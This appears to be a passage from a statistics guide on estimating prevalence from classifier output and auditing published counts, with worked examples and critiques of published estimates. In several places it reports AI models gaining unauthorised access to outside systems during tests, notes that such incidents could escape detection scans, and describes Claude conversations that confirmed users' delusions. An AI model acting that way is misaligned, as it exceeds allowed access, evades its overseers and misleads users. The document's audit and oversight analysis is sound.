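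Zhang and Martinez's beta-binomial model instead gives each item its own probability of a yes answer. These probabilities follow a beta distribution whose mean is the tpr for positives and the fpr for negatives, and ρ determines how much they vary. The model generally needs at least five answers per item. On the 150 balanced items, its intervals for prevalence and for the fpr each contained the human-label value in about 90% of cases, but the fpr intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide.

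The model's accuracy depends on J. The average error in the estimated prevalence was 2.7 points when J was above 0.8, but 33.5 points when it was below 0.2. Some judges in the second group accepted incorrect responses more often than correct ones. Without labels, the model can't detect this, because it fits the judges' answers equally well with the two classes swapped.

Adding true labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error from 12.2 to 2.7 points where J was positive, and from 27.3 to 4.0 points where it was not. These gains are too optimistic, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items so that their share of correct responses nearly matched that of the whole sample. They also ran a fairer test, a simulation in which 50 of 500 items were labelled at random and the true prevalence was 30%. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

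| Method | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 | J = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial model without labels | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| Beta-binomial model with 50 labels | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| The 50 labels alone | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

With a weak judge, almost all the useful information comes from the labels. They correct the prevalence estimate, but among items where J is positive, they don't help identify which ones are actually positive. The beta-binomial model also had an advantage here because the simulated data followed its assumptions exactly.

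None of these tests involved a rare class. The lowest prevalence was 24%, and an estimate that is off by three or four percentage points would be useless for a class with a prevalence of 0.1%. Asking the judge repeatedly also can't reveal a borderline item that it accepts every time.

### Errors and disagreements about the definition

All these methods assume that each item has a true label. Sometimes people disagree about a label because one of them overlooked something, and a careful second look resolves the disagreement. In other cases they agree on the facts but not on what should count as a positive.

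In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label 3,249 texts using five published definitions of a protest. The share of texts labelled as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%, depending on the definition and the model. One text described about a dozen people outside a school demanding a resignation. It counted as a protest under a definition that requires three participants, but not under one that requires 50.

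Switching between definitions changed 40% to 47% of the protest labels on average, while rewording a definition without changing its meaning changed 6% to 12%. The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection of news reports.

For a rare class, small differences in labels can produce large differences in estimated prevalence. Google's Gemma 4 labelled 600 online comments using four definitions of hate speech. The labels from any pair of definitions differed on an average of only 3.4% of comments, but the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 0.3% (about two comments) to 2.8% (about 17). Because these counts are small, the exact ratio between them is uncertain.

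A majority vote can hide a disagreement about what a label means. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three annotators decided whether edits changed the meaning of scientific claims. When an edit added a phrase identifying something more precisely, one annotator counted it as a change in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. The written instructions didn't cover such edits. A majority vote would have labeled almost all of them as preserving the meaning, without anyone deciding whether they should count as changes.

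Annotators may also apply their own definition. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found that changing the definition of bias generally affected language models' labels more than people's. The researchers suspect that people partly rely on their existing idea of bias. If so, some of a model's apparent errors against human labels may be cases where it followed the written definition more closely than the annotators did.

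In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that labels can also vary because a person who finds both yes and no reasonable may have to choose one. In their simulations, forcing a choice led to lower prevalence estimates than letting people select every reasonable answer. They recommend adding a "maybe" option where possible. An analyst can then report prevalence with and without the uncertain items.

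That range can be very wide. Under one definition of a protest, Gemma 4 labelled 9.1% of the texts as protests and 63.2% as impossible to decide, often because a report did not mention a fact that the definition required. The estimated prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 72%, depending on how the analyst treats the undecided texts.

A change in definition can also look like a trend. When the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting labour strikes in its 2024 guidelines, the share of texts that Gemma 4 labelled as protests fell from 68.6% to 61.3%. To guard against this, Pinterest has specialists relabel a fixed set of items whenever a policy changes, and periodically relabels older samples under the new policy.

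## Auditing a published count or prevalence

Suppose a company announces that region B has 48,600 kiln tiles. This is the adjusted count, and it is too high because the classifier mistakes running tracks and other look-alikes for kilns. The true count is 20,000. A regulator who did not build the classifier and does not know about the look-alikes has to decide whether to rely on the published figure.

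Reviewing a small random sample of the classifier's labels is a weak check on the claim. In region B, about 96% of the labels are right, and between 98% and 99% would be if the claim were true, so a regulator who reviewed 100 random tiles would have to distinguish about four errors from one or two. Reviewing the most confident predictions is even more misleading, because 72% of the tiles in the top score bin contain a kiln, compared with 34% of all flagged tiles. Complaints are also a poor guide, because a landowner may object to a false alarm, but the owner of a missed kiln has no reason to report it.

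Because a total depends on both false positives and misses, an auditor needs random samples of both flagged and unflagged items.

### Fixing the claim and the list of items

The auditor first states the claim precisely enough that a sample could contradict it, specifying the unit, population, date and definition. A count of kilns differs from a count of kiln tiles, because one tile can hold three kilns and one kiln can straddle two tiles. The company also has to say whether disused kilns count and when the satellite took the images.

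Many published claims are too loose to audit. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Even a numerical claim can be ambiguous. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that its central estimate was just below two and was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. An auditor would pass the claim if they checked only the central estimate, but not if they asked whether the evidence ruled out a factor of two.

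Next, the auditor needs the full list of items with the classifier's output for each. In region B, the list should have a million tiles that cover the region without gaps or duplicates, and 53,280 of them should be flagged. The auditor can rerun the classifier on a few hundred tiles to check that the listed outputs came from it.

A sample drawn from a list can't reveal items missing from that list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed its models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access,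 which contained a fourth case.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The company should hand over the list before the auditor picks the random numbers. If the company knew which tiles the auditor would check, it could correct only those. Colorado's election officials finalize the list of ballots first, then roll ten-sided dice in public to seed the random number generator. Anyone can then repeat the draw.

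As in the labelling plan for region B, the auditor draws flagged and unflagged tiles separately, then shuffles them together, because a labeller who knows that the classifier flagged a tile may be more willing to label it a kiln when unsure. Kilns will be scarce in the shuffled batch, and people tend to miss more positives when they expect few, as in the blood cell experiments. Adding 50 tiles with known kilns lets the auditor measure how many the labellers miss.

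For every flagged tile without a kiln, the labellers also record what it does show. Specialists recheck any kiln found among the unflagged tiles, since each one adds so much to the estimate. They should also recheck some of the tiles labelled empty, because rechecking only the kilns could lower the estimate but never raise it.

The auditor then calculates the total from the individual labels, not from the company's summary of them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. When METR (2026) reviewed the report, it found that the company's summary had counted one missing response as a negative. Similarly, a kiln audit should not count a tile hidden by cloud as empty.

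METR also objected to the survey's small sample and question framing. It still agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since. An auditor should likewise judge whether a published figure is right separately from whether the producer's evidence supports it.

Finally, before seeing any labels, the auditor must set a rule for comparing the result with the claim. For region B, the rule could set a tolerance of 25% either way, which gives a range of 36,450 to 60,750 kiln tiles. The auditor confirms the claim if the audit's whole interval falls inside that range, and rejects it if the whole interval falls outside. If the interval straddles a limit, the audit is inconclusive and needs more labels. The tolerance has to suit the sample size. With 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged tiles, an audit would usually confirm a true claim at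 a tolerance of 25%, but hardly ever at 10%.

### The audit of region B

The company's figure rests on a true positive rate of 90%, so it implies a particular precision:

implied precision = tpr × claimed count / number flagged = 0.9 × 48,600 / 53,280 = 82%

The other tenth of the claimed kilns, 4,860, should be in the unflagged tiles. The table compares these predictions with what the auditor might find.

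| | Flagged tiles | Unflagged tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles in the region | 53,280 | 946,720 |
| Tiles sampled | 200 | 1,000 |
| Kiln tiles expected in the sample if the claim is true | 164 | 5 |
| Kiln tiles found | 68 | 0 |
| Estimated kiln tiles in the region | 18,100 | 0 |
| Range | 14,600 to 21,900 | 0 to 3,500 |

Precision is 34%, not 82%. Adding the two ranges gives a total of about 14,600 to 25,300 kiln tiles. This interval is cautious, because the two sampling errors are unlikely to both be that large in the same direction. The whole interval lies below 36,450, so the auditor rejects the claim.

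The auditor also needed to check unflagged tiles, because the company could otherwise reply that its classifier had missed more kilns than expected and that the total was still right. If only 18,100 flagged tiles contain a kiln, the total can be right only if another 30,500 unflagged tiles do too. A sample of 1,000 unflagged tiles would then include about 32 with a kiln, but the auditor found none.

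A small sample is enough to detect an error this large. Suppose the auditor checked 20 flagged tiles and rejected the implied precision of 82% if ten or fewer contained a kiln. The auditor would reject it about 96% of the time in region B, but only once in 1,000 audits if precision really were 82%.

The labellers' notes help to explain the error. Of the 132 flagged tiles without a kiln, about 113 would show a running track or another look-alike. The company could use this information to retrain its classifier and look for other regions where these look-alikes are common.

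Breaking the results down by district is less reliable. If region B had ten districts of similar size, each would have about 20 flagged tiles in the sample, and the margin of error on its precision would be about ±21 percentage points. Samples that small are enough to spot a district where nearly every flag is false, but not to rank the districts. Even if the company's figures were right everywhere, testing each district at the usual 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so a suspicious district needs a fresh sample of its own.

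### Why missed items cost more to check

If a share x of the unflagged tiles contain a kiln, the chance that n random ones contain none is (1 − x)ⁿ. The largest x that leaves at least a 5% chance of finding none is approximately

x = 3/n

With 1,000 tiles this is 0.3%, and 0.3% of 946,720 is about 2,800 missed kiln tiles. (The table's limit of 3,500 is higher because it uses 97.5% confidence.) The group is so large that the classifier could have missed thousands of kiln tiles even though the 1,000 checked tiles contained none.

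Doubling the number of labels only halves the limit. The auditor would need to label 2,000 tiles and find no kilns to bring it down to 1,400, and about 28,400 to bring it down to 100. A margin of ±1,000 kiln tiles also takes more labels in region B's unflagged group (about 7,300) than in its flagged group (about 2,400). If the region had only 1,000 kiln tiles in all, a sample of 1,000 unflagged tiles with no kilns would still leave a limit of 2,800, nearly three times the true total.

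Checking the classifier against a list of known kilns from another source, such as tax records, takes less work. Suppose the auditor finds 200 tiles with registered kilns and the classifier flagged 180 of them. Its tpr is then between about 85% and 94%. Given the 18,000 flagged kiln tiles, this implies that the classifier missed between 1,200 and 3,200 others, which is roughly as precise as an estimate from checking 7,300 random unflagged tiles. But registered kilns may be bigger and easier to see than the rest, in which case the classifier misses more kilns than this calculation suggests.

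Anthropic's search for incidents was an extreme case of the same problem. After finding the fourth one, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude, the company's AI model, then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. If auditors drew 10,000 of the remaining 472 million transcripts at random and found no incidents, there could still be about 140,000 among the 472 million. The result therefore depends on whether a model can reach an outside system without leaving any of the signs the first scan looked for. Finding the four known incidents is only modest evidence that the search works, because a search that caught half of all such incidents would find all four one time in 16.

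### Audits of accounts, elections and platforms

Accountants have long treated overstatement and omission as separate problems. To test whether a company has overstated its sales, auditors sample entries from the ledger and look for the invoices and deliveries that support them. An omitted debt has no ledger entry, so auditors start from outside documents, such as suppliers' statements, and check whether each appears in the books. The tax list serves as the outside document in the kiln audit.

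Many auditors use monetary unit sampling, in which every dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to enter the sample as a $100 one. The auditor sets the tolerable error beforehand and uses the zero-found bound to calculate the sample size. For accounts of $10 million and a tolerable error of $300,000 (3%), the auditor needs 100 sampled dollars with no errors. Pinterest similarly weights items by their views.

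BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an international auditing standard, also separates five roles: the party responsible for the subject matter, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the check, the practitioner who carries out the check, and the people who will rely on the result. A company may fill the first three roles itself, but not the fourth. Brundage (2026) notes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate financial statements.

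A risk-limiting election audit puts the burden of proof on the published result. Officials examine randomly drawn paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong winner in place. The statistician Philip Stark developed the method in the late 2000s, and Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

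An auditor can adapt the method to kilns. Suppose the auditor will accept the company's claimed precision of 82% only after ruling out a precision of 60% or less. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and checks random flagged tiles one at a time, multiplying the score by 82/60, or about 1.37, for each tile with a kiln and by 18/40, or 0.45, for each tile without one. The auditor accepts the claim if the score reaches 20. If precision is 60% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however many tiles the auditor checks. If precision is 82%, reaching 20 usually takes about 30 tiles. In region B the score would fall towards zero, and the company would have to withdraw the claim or pay for a check of all 53,280 flagged tiles.

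Stopping early is safe here because the rule accounts for it. An auditor who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every label, and stopped as soon as it excluded the claimed value, would reject true claims more than 5% of the time.

Social media regulation has gone less far. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, which can show when a classifier works well in English but badly in Estonian. They must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to some data.

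An error rate for automated decisions does not measure prevalence, and it can even misstate how often the decisions are wrong. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 200,000 of them wrongly. If users successfully appeal 5% of the wrong removals, the platform reverses 10,000. If it counted only reversals as errors, it would report an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 20%. Appeals against removals also provide no information about violating posts that the system never flagged.

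Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, hired the accounting firm EY to examine the figures in its content enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021, including prevalence. EY concluded that Meta had stated them fairly according to Meta's own criteria. Such an audit can catch a wrong calculation or a badly drawn sample, but the company still decides what counts as a violation.

### Access, privacy and the producer's choices

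A company can give auditors satellite tiles, but it often can't share private messages, medical records or the transcripts of unreleased AI models. When it can't, auditors can draw and label the sample on the company's premises. They then need to publish only the size of each group, the number of items sampled from it and the number of positives among them. Readers can recalculate the total from these figures, which reveal nothing about any one person unless a group is tiny. Privacy is therefore a reason to control who sees the items, but it rarely justifies withholding the results.

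The harder problem is deciding how much control the producer keeps over the evidence. In late 2026, AI companies made agreements with outside evaluators that divide this control in several ways. These evaluators assess risks rather than counts, but an auditor of a prevalence figure would have to negotiate the same points.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but removed nothing. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public report led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would conclude.

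Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader terms. Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It also thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

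OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For comparison, the table includes the terms of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026).

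| Evaluator | Company | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator can disclose about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October review | Anthropic | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR, November review | Anthropic | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
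| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refused confirmations limit the conclusions |

The right to describe these limits matters because readers otherwise can't tell a clean result from a censored one, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see them. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public version with an unredacted copy and assessed the scope and justification of Anthropic's redactions.

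A producer that lets auditors publish freely can still influence the result by choosing what they sample. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Whichever account is right, even a perfect random sample from one stage of training supports conclusions only about that stage, just as a sample from region A can't determine the count in region B.

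Auditors also need to talk to the people who built the list, because they are more likely to hear about a missing batch of data from an engineer than to find it by sampling. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Von Arx objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

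The producer can also choose among definitions and estimates. A company that learned the audit's result first could decide to count disused kilns, so it has to commit to a dated definition before the audit sample is drawn. It can also calculate many estimates and publish the one it prefers. If a team makes 20 equally precise, unbiased estimates of the same quantity, with independent errors, the highest will on average be 1.9 standard errors too high. The published interval usually won't account for the other 19 estimates.

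### What a producer should disclose

With the following information, outsiders could check a published count or prevalence, or at least see which parts of it they have to take on trust:

- The exact claim, including the unit, the population, the dates and the written definition of a positive, with the date when the producer adopted it.
- The number of items in the population, how the producer compiled the list, and what the list leaves out.
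- The version of the classifier, its threshold, and the number of items it flagged in each place and period.
- The raw figure, the corrected figure and the formula that connects them.
- Where and when the producer measured the error rates, with the counts behind them. "20 false positives in 2,000 tiles from region A" is more useful than "an fpr of 1%".
- Any labels from the target population, with each item's chance of selection and separate results for flagged and unflagged items.
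- Who labelled the items, what instructions they had, whether they saw the classifier's answer, how often they disagreed with specialists, and how many items they couldn't decide.
- An interval, with a list of the sources of error it covers and those it ignores.
- Other estimates that the producer calculated but did not publish as its main figure, and any change of definition, classifier or labellers since the previous figure.
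- Who audited the figure and who paid them, what they asked to see and were refused, and whether redactions affected their conclusions.

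## Four published estimates examined

The true count in region B is known because the survey is invented. Nobody knows the true value behind a real estimate, but readers can still ask what the producer counted, how it measured the classifier's errors, whether the interval accounts for those errors, and whether the remaining error makes the estimate too high or too low.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often conversations with Claude could badly distort a user's view of reality. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, 2026) measures hostile political language in German tweets. *AI-based satellite survey offers independent assessment of migratory wildebeest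 numbers* (Duporge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts migratory wildebeest in satellite images.

| Source | Main figure | Evidence on classifier error | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.15% and 0.07% of weekly users | No error rates given | No interval |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% of conversations | 50 conversations labelled by one person | Sampling error only |
| Pournaki and Olbrich | 32.7% of tweets | 1,000 random tweets labelled by two people | Sampling and classifier error |
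| Duporge and colleagues | 502,917 or 533,137 animals in 2023 | Precision and recall of each model | No interval |

### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly users from the same month, which would make these shares about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates are based on what people type, so they leave out anyone who is suicidal but never mentions it to ChatGPT.

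OpenAI does not say whether it corrected these shares for classifier error. In a footnote, it explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a rare disease. If the published figures are simply flagged shares, then

true share = published share × precision / recall

If the precision were 40% and the recall 80%, the true share of users with signs of suicidal planning would be 0.075%, half the published figure. If the two rates were swapped, it would be 0.3%, twice the published figure. An overcount is more likely given the footnote, because a detector set to miss few real cases usually produces more false positives, such as a novelist's draft or a question about a friend.

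Counting users instead of conversations can raise the false positive rate. If one flagged conversation is enough to count a user, people who chat more are more likely to be counted by mistake. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000 would flag about 0.15% of users who had 15 conversations in a week, even if none of them were at risk. The share would be smaller if the same few users kept triggering the detector. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turns flagged messages into a count of users.

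It publishes shares of messages as well as shares of users, but the two are not always comparable. For suicide, the share of messages (0.05%) includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The figures for different risks also overlap, so they can't be added up.

OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the numbers "may change materially" as its definitions and methods develop. A lower figure next year would therefore not by itself show that fewer users were in crisis. The current figures would be much more informative if clinicians reviewed 400 randomly chosen flagged users, which would let OpenAI report the precision of its flagging to within about five percentage points. Measuring the misses among hundreds of millions of unflagged users would be much harder.

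### Conversations that could distort reality

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, sampled 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. A severe rating for reality distortion potential means, for example, that Claude confirmed a user's delusion or supplied fabricated information, whether or not the user believed what Claude said.

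Opus gave this rating to 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. The researchers calculated their intervals with the Wilson score method, which here gives about 0.072% to 0.081%. That method assumes every rating is correct. If no conversation had been severe, a false positive rate of 0.076% would have produced the same figure and interval. Only conversations that passed the first screen could be rated severe, so Opus would have had to misjudge about 1% of those to produce that false positive rate.

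The validation can't rule out an error rate that low. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, and the researchers included extra cases that a classifier had predicted to be severe. Opus gave the same rating as the person in 74% of comparisons and was within one level in 96%.

The paper's main text cites the second figure, but that figure is weak evidence about false severe ratings. Rating a moderate conversation as severe counts as agreement within one level, so a classifier could make that mistake every time and still score 100%. There are also too few conversations. Even if Opus had made no false severe ratings in 50 random conversations that had passed the screen, the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

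One reader objected online that misreadings alone could exceed a rate this low, and expected many borderline conversations for every severe one. The paper's numbers support the second point. Its analysis of reality distortion draws on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, so moderate ratings outnumber severe ones by at least five to one. If Opus had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 670 of the 1,140 severe ratings. Across all scales in the validation set, 22% of ratings were off by exactly one level, in either direction.

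The screening step lowers the estimate. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, Haiku removed 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for any kind of distortion. If it also removed 11.7% of the severe reality distortion cases, the corrected figure would be 0.086% instead of 0.076%. This adjustment is small compared with the possible effect of false positives, which could account for the whole estimate. It may also be too large, because the test treated Opus's ratings as correct, and Opus may have rated some of the removed conversations too severely.

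The loss rate may not apply to the main sample either. About 22% of the feedback conversations passed the screen, compared with 7% in the main sample, so the two populations differ.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, such as acting on them. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations (interval 0.045% to 0.052%). They checked this classifier on only a handful of positive examples, but argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections when they searched the larger data set for those examples. That search would reveal a false positive rate of several per cent. But a rate of 0.048% would produce only two or three spurious detections in 5,000 conversations and could still account for the entire estimate.

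They call this figure a likely lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The argument is sound for missed cases but does not account for false positives.

Comparisons between topics have a similar problem. The estimated share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% for software development. The ordering is plausible, but personal conversations probably contain more borderline cases, so the false positive rate is likely higher for them. Without separate error rates for each topic, the size of the gap is uncertain.

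Privacy rules prevented people from reading the main sample, but the researchers could label a random sample of the feedback conversations rated severe. Precision is probably higher in feedback data than in ordinary use, because relevant conversations are more common there. The measured precision would be a rough upper limit on precision in ordinary use, and a low value would show that the published figure is too high.

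### Antagonising tweets

For a data set of 17,666,756 tweets, an interval covering only sampling error would be about ±0.02 percentage points. Pournaki and Olbrich did not report this interval, because almost all of their uncertainty comes from the classifier. They instead used prediction-powered inference, which gave a margin of ±2.5 points, more than 100 times as wide.

The two researchers measured antagonisation, which means portraying someone as an enemy or threat, or attacking them with contempt. A tweet that objected to a person's actions or ideas without doing either counted as criticism. The tweets came from the topics that trended most often in Germany each day between 2021 and 2023. Qwen3 32B, an open-weight language model, classified all of them, and the researchers labelled a random 1,000.

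Pournaki and Olbrich had already grouped accounts into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp according to who retweeted whom, leaving some unassigned. They estimated the classifier's error separately in each group. The last column of the table shows what the adjusted count would be with one true positive rate (77%) and one false positive rate (13%) for everyone, both calculated from all 1,000 labels.

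| Accounts | Labels | Classifier's share | Corrected share | Adjusted count with shared rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 377 | 28.9% | 28.4% ± 4.0 | 24.2% |
| Right-leaning | 344 | 46.2% | 48.8% ± 4.6 | 51.3% |
| Unassigned | 279 | 26.8% | 18.9% ± 4.5 | 20.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 34.2% | 32.7% ± 2.5 | 32.5% |

The correction for the whole data set was only 1.5 points, but the classifier overcounted by 7.9 points among unassigned accounts and undercounted by 2.6 points among right-leaning ones. The gap between the two camps is 17 points in the raw output and 20 after correction. Correcting with shared error rates would have given a gap of 27 points. The finding that right-leaning accounts antagonised more therefore holds under all three methods, although the interval does not account for errors in assigning accounts to camps.

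The classifier added little precision. The 1,000 labels alone would have given a margin of ±2.9 points for the whole data set, and adding the 17.7 million classifications narrowed it only as much as about 340 more labels would have. Pournaki and Olbrich used basic PPI, but PPI++ would have narrowed the margin to about ±2.3 points. It would also have given an estimate of about 21% for unassigned accounts instead of 18.9%, because the sample from that group by chance contained too many flagged tweets.

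As the researchers state, the trend over time rests on a stronger assumption, that the classifier's errors were stable. The estimated share of antagonising tweets rose from 28.4% between October 2021 and July 2022 to 37.2% in the same months a year later. The researchers calculated one correction from all 1,000 labels and subtracted the same 1.5 points from every month's raw estimate, so the corrected rise is identical to the rise in the raw output.

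"Stable" can mean that the net error (false positives minus misses, as a share of all tweets) stays constant, as their method assumes, or that tpr and fpr do. If tpr and fpr had stayed constant, the net error would have changed as antagonising tweets became more common. The estimated rise would then be the raw rise of 8.8 points divided by the classifier's J of 0.64, or nearly 14 points, and the published figure would be too low.

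The error rates could also have changed as new topics and different users appeared. The net error differed between right-leaning and unassigned accounts by more than ten points, which is more than the whole rise, so a moderate change in who was tweeting could explain part of the trend. The existing labels could help to test this. If the tweets were spread evenly over time, about 360 labelled tweets would fall in each ten-month period, enough to estimate the change with a margin of about ±6 points.

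The comparison with ordinary tweets is weaker. Pournaki and Olbrich estimate that 18.2% of a random sample of German tweets were antagonising, compared with 32.5% in trending topics over the same four months. They labelled no tweets from the random sample and assumed that the classifier made the same errors there. If its true and false positive rates were the same, the adjusted share would be about 10%. The true share could be closer to 18% if everyday tweets are easier to classify than political ones. Trending topics were probably more hostile than ordinary tweets in either case, but estimating the size of the difference would require labelled tweets from the random sample.

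Two smaller problems affect all of these figures. The researchers refined their prompt and chose among 34 models using the same 1,000 tweets they later used for the correction, so the classifier probably performs slightly better on those tweets than on the rest. They also disagreed at first on about a quarter of the labels, often over where criticism becomes ridicule. They settled these cases by discussion and computed the interval as if the resulting labels were all correct.

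### Wildebeest in the Serengeti

About 1.3 million wildebeest are widely thought to migrate through the Serengeti and Masai Mara each year. Duporge and colleagues ran two detection models on satellite images of more than 4,000 square kilometres and found fewer than 600,000. One model, U-Net, classifies pixels, and the other, YOLOv8, detects whole objects. The last column of the table gives each count corrected for the published precision and recall, assuming that wildebeest were as dense in the survey area as in the validation images.

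| Year and model | Count | Precision | Recall | Count × precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, U-Net | 324,202 | 72.2% | 73.9% | 316,700 |
| 2022, YOLOv8 | 337,926 | 73.9% | 78.1% | 319,800 |
| 2023, U-Net | 502,917 | 83.2% | 83.8% | 499,300 |
| 2023, YOLOv8 | 533,137 | 74.3% | 80.2% | 493,900 |

For U-Net in 2023, false positives and misses almost cancel, but they would not where animals are sparser. For every 1,000 wildebeest in the validation images, the model finds 838 and adds about 169 false positives, for a total of about 1,007. If the same area held only 100 wildebeest, the model would find about 84. With the same 169 false positives, it would count about 253, roughly 2.5 times the true number.

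False positives can only raise the total, so they cannot explain why it is so low. The models also count zebras and possibly elands, which travel with the herds and look the same at this resolution, so the researchers say their figure may be too high.

Missed animals could lower the total, but the measured detection errors are far too small to explain a drop from 1.3 million. If that many animals had been visible, U-Net would have had to detect only about a third of them to produce its 2023 count, and its measured recall was 84%. That recall figure excludes animals hidden under trees, because labelers couldn't see them in the images. Duporge and colleagues think it unlikely that trees concealed half a million wildebeest.

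Error rates also varied between images. *Deep learning enables satellite-based monitoring of large populations of terrestrial mammals* (Wu et al., 2023) had reported an F1 score of about 85% for the method behind the survey. U-Net's F1 score was 83% on the 2023 images but only 73% on the 2022 images.

In an interview for Mongabay's *Scientists rethink Serengeti migration numbers with satellite AI tools* (2025), Duporge pointed out that the two models gave similar totals. In 2023 they differed by only 6%. But the team trained both models on the same labelled animals (70,417, according to University of Oxford's *AI satellite survey challenges long-standing estimates of Serengeti wildebeest numbers*) and ran them on the same images. If the labellers mistook zebras for wildebeest, both models would repeat the mistake, and neither could count animals under trees or outside the images. Their agreement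 makes a fault in one model's design less likely, but it is weak evidence that the total is right.

The largest uncertainty is how much of the herd was in the images. The U-Net count rose by 55% from 2022 to 2023, much faster than wildebeest can breed. The 2022 image was taken on 6 August and the 2023 image on 28 August. The researchers wrote in *The great wildebeest migration seen from space* (AIhub, 2025) that smaller herds were expected earlier in the month, so many animals were probably outside the imaged area, at least in 2022.

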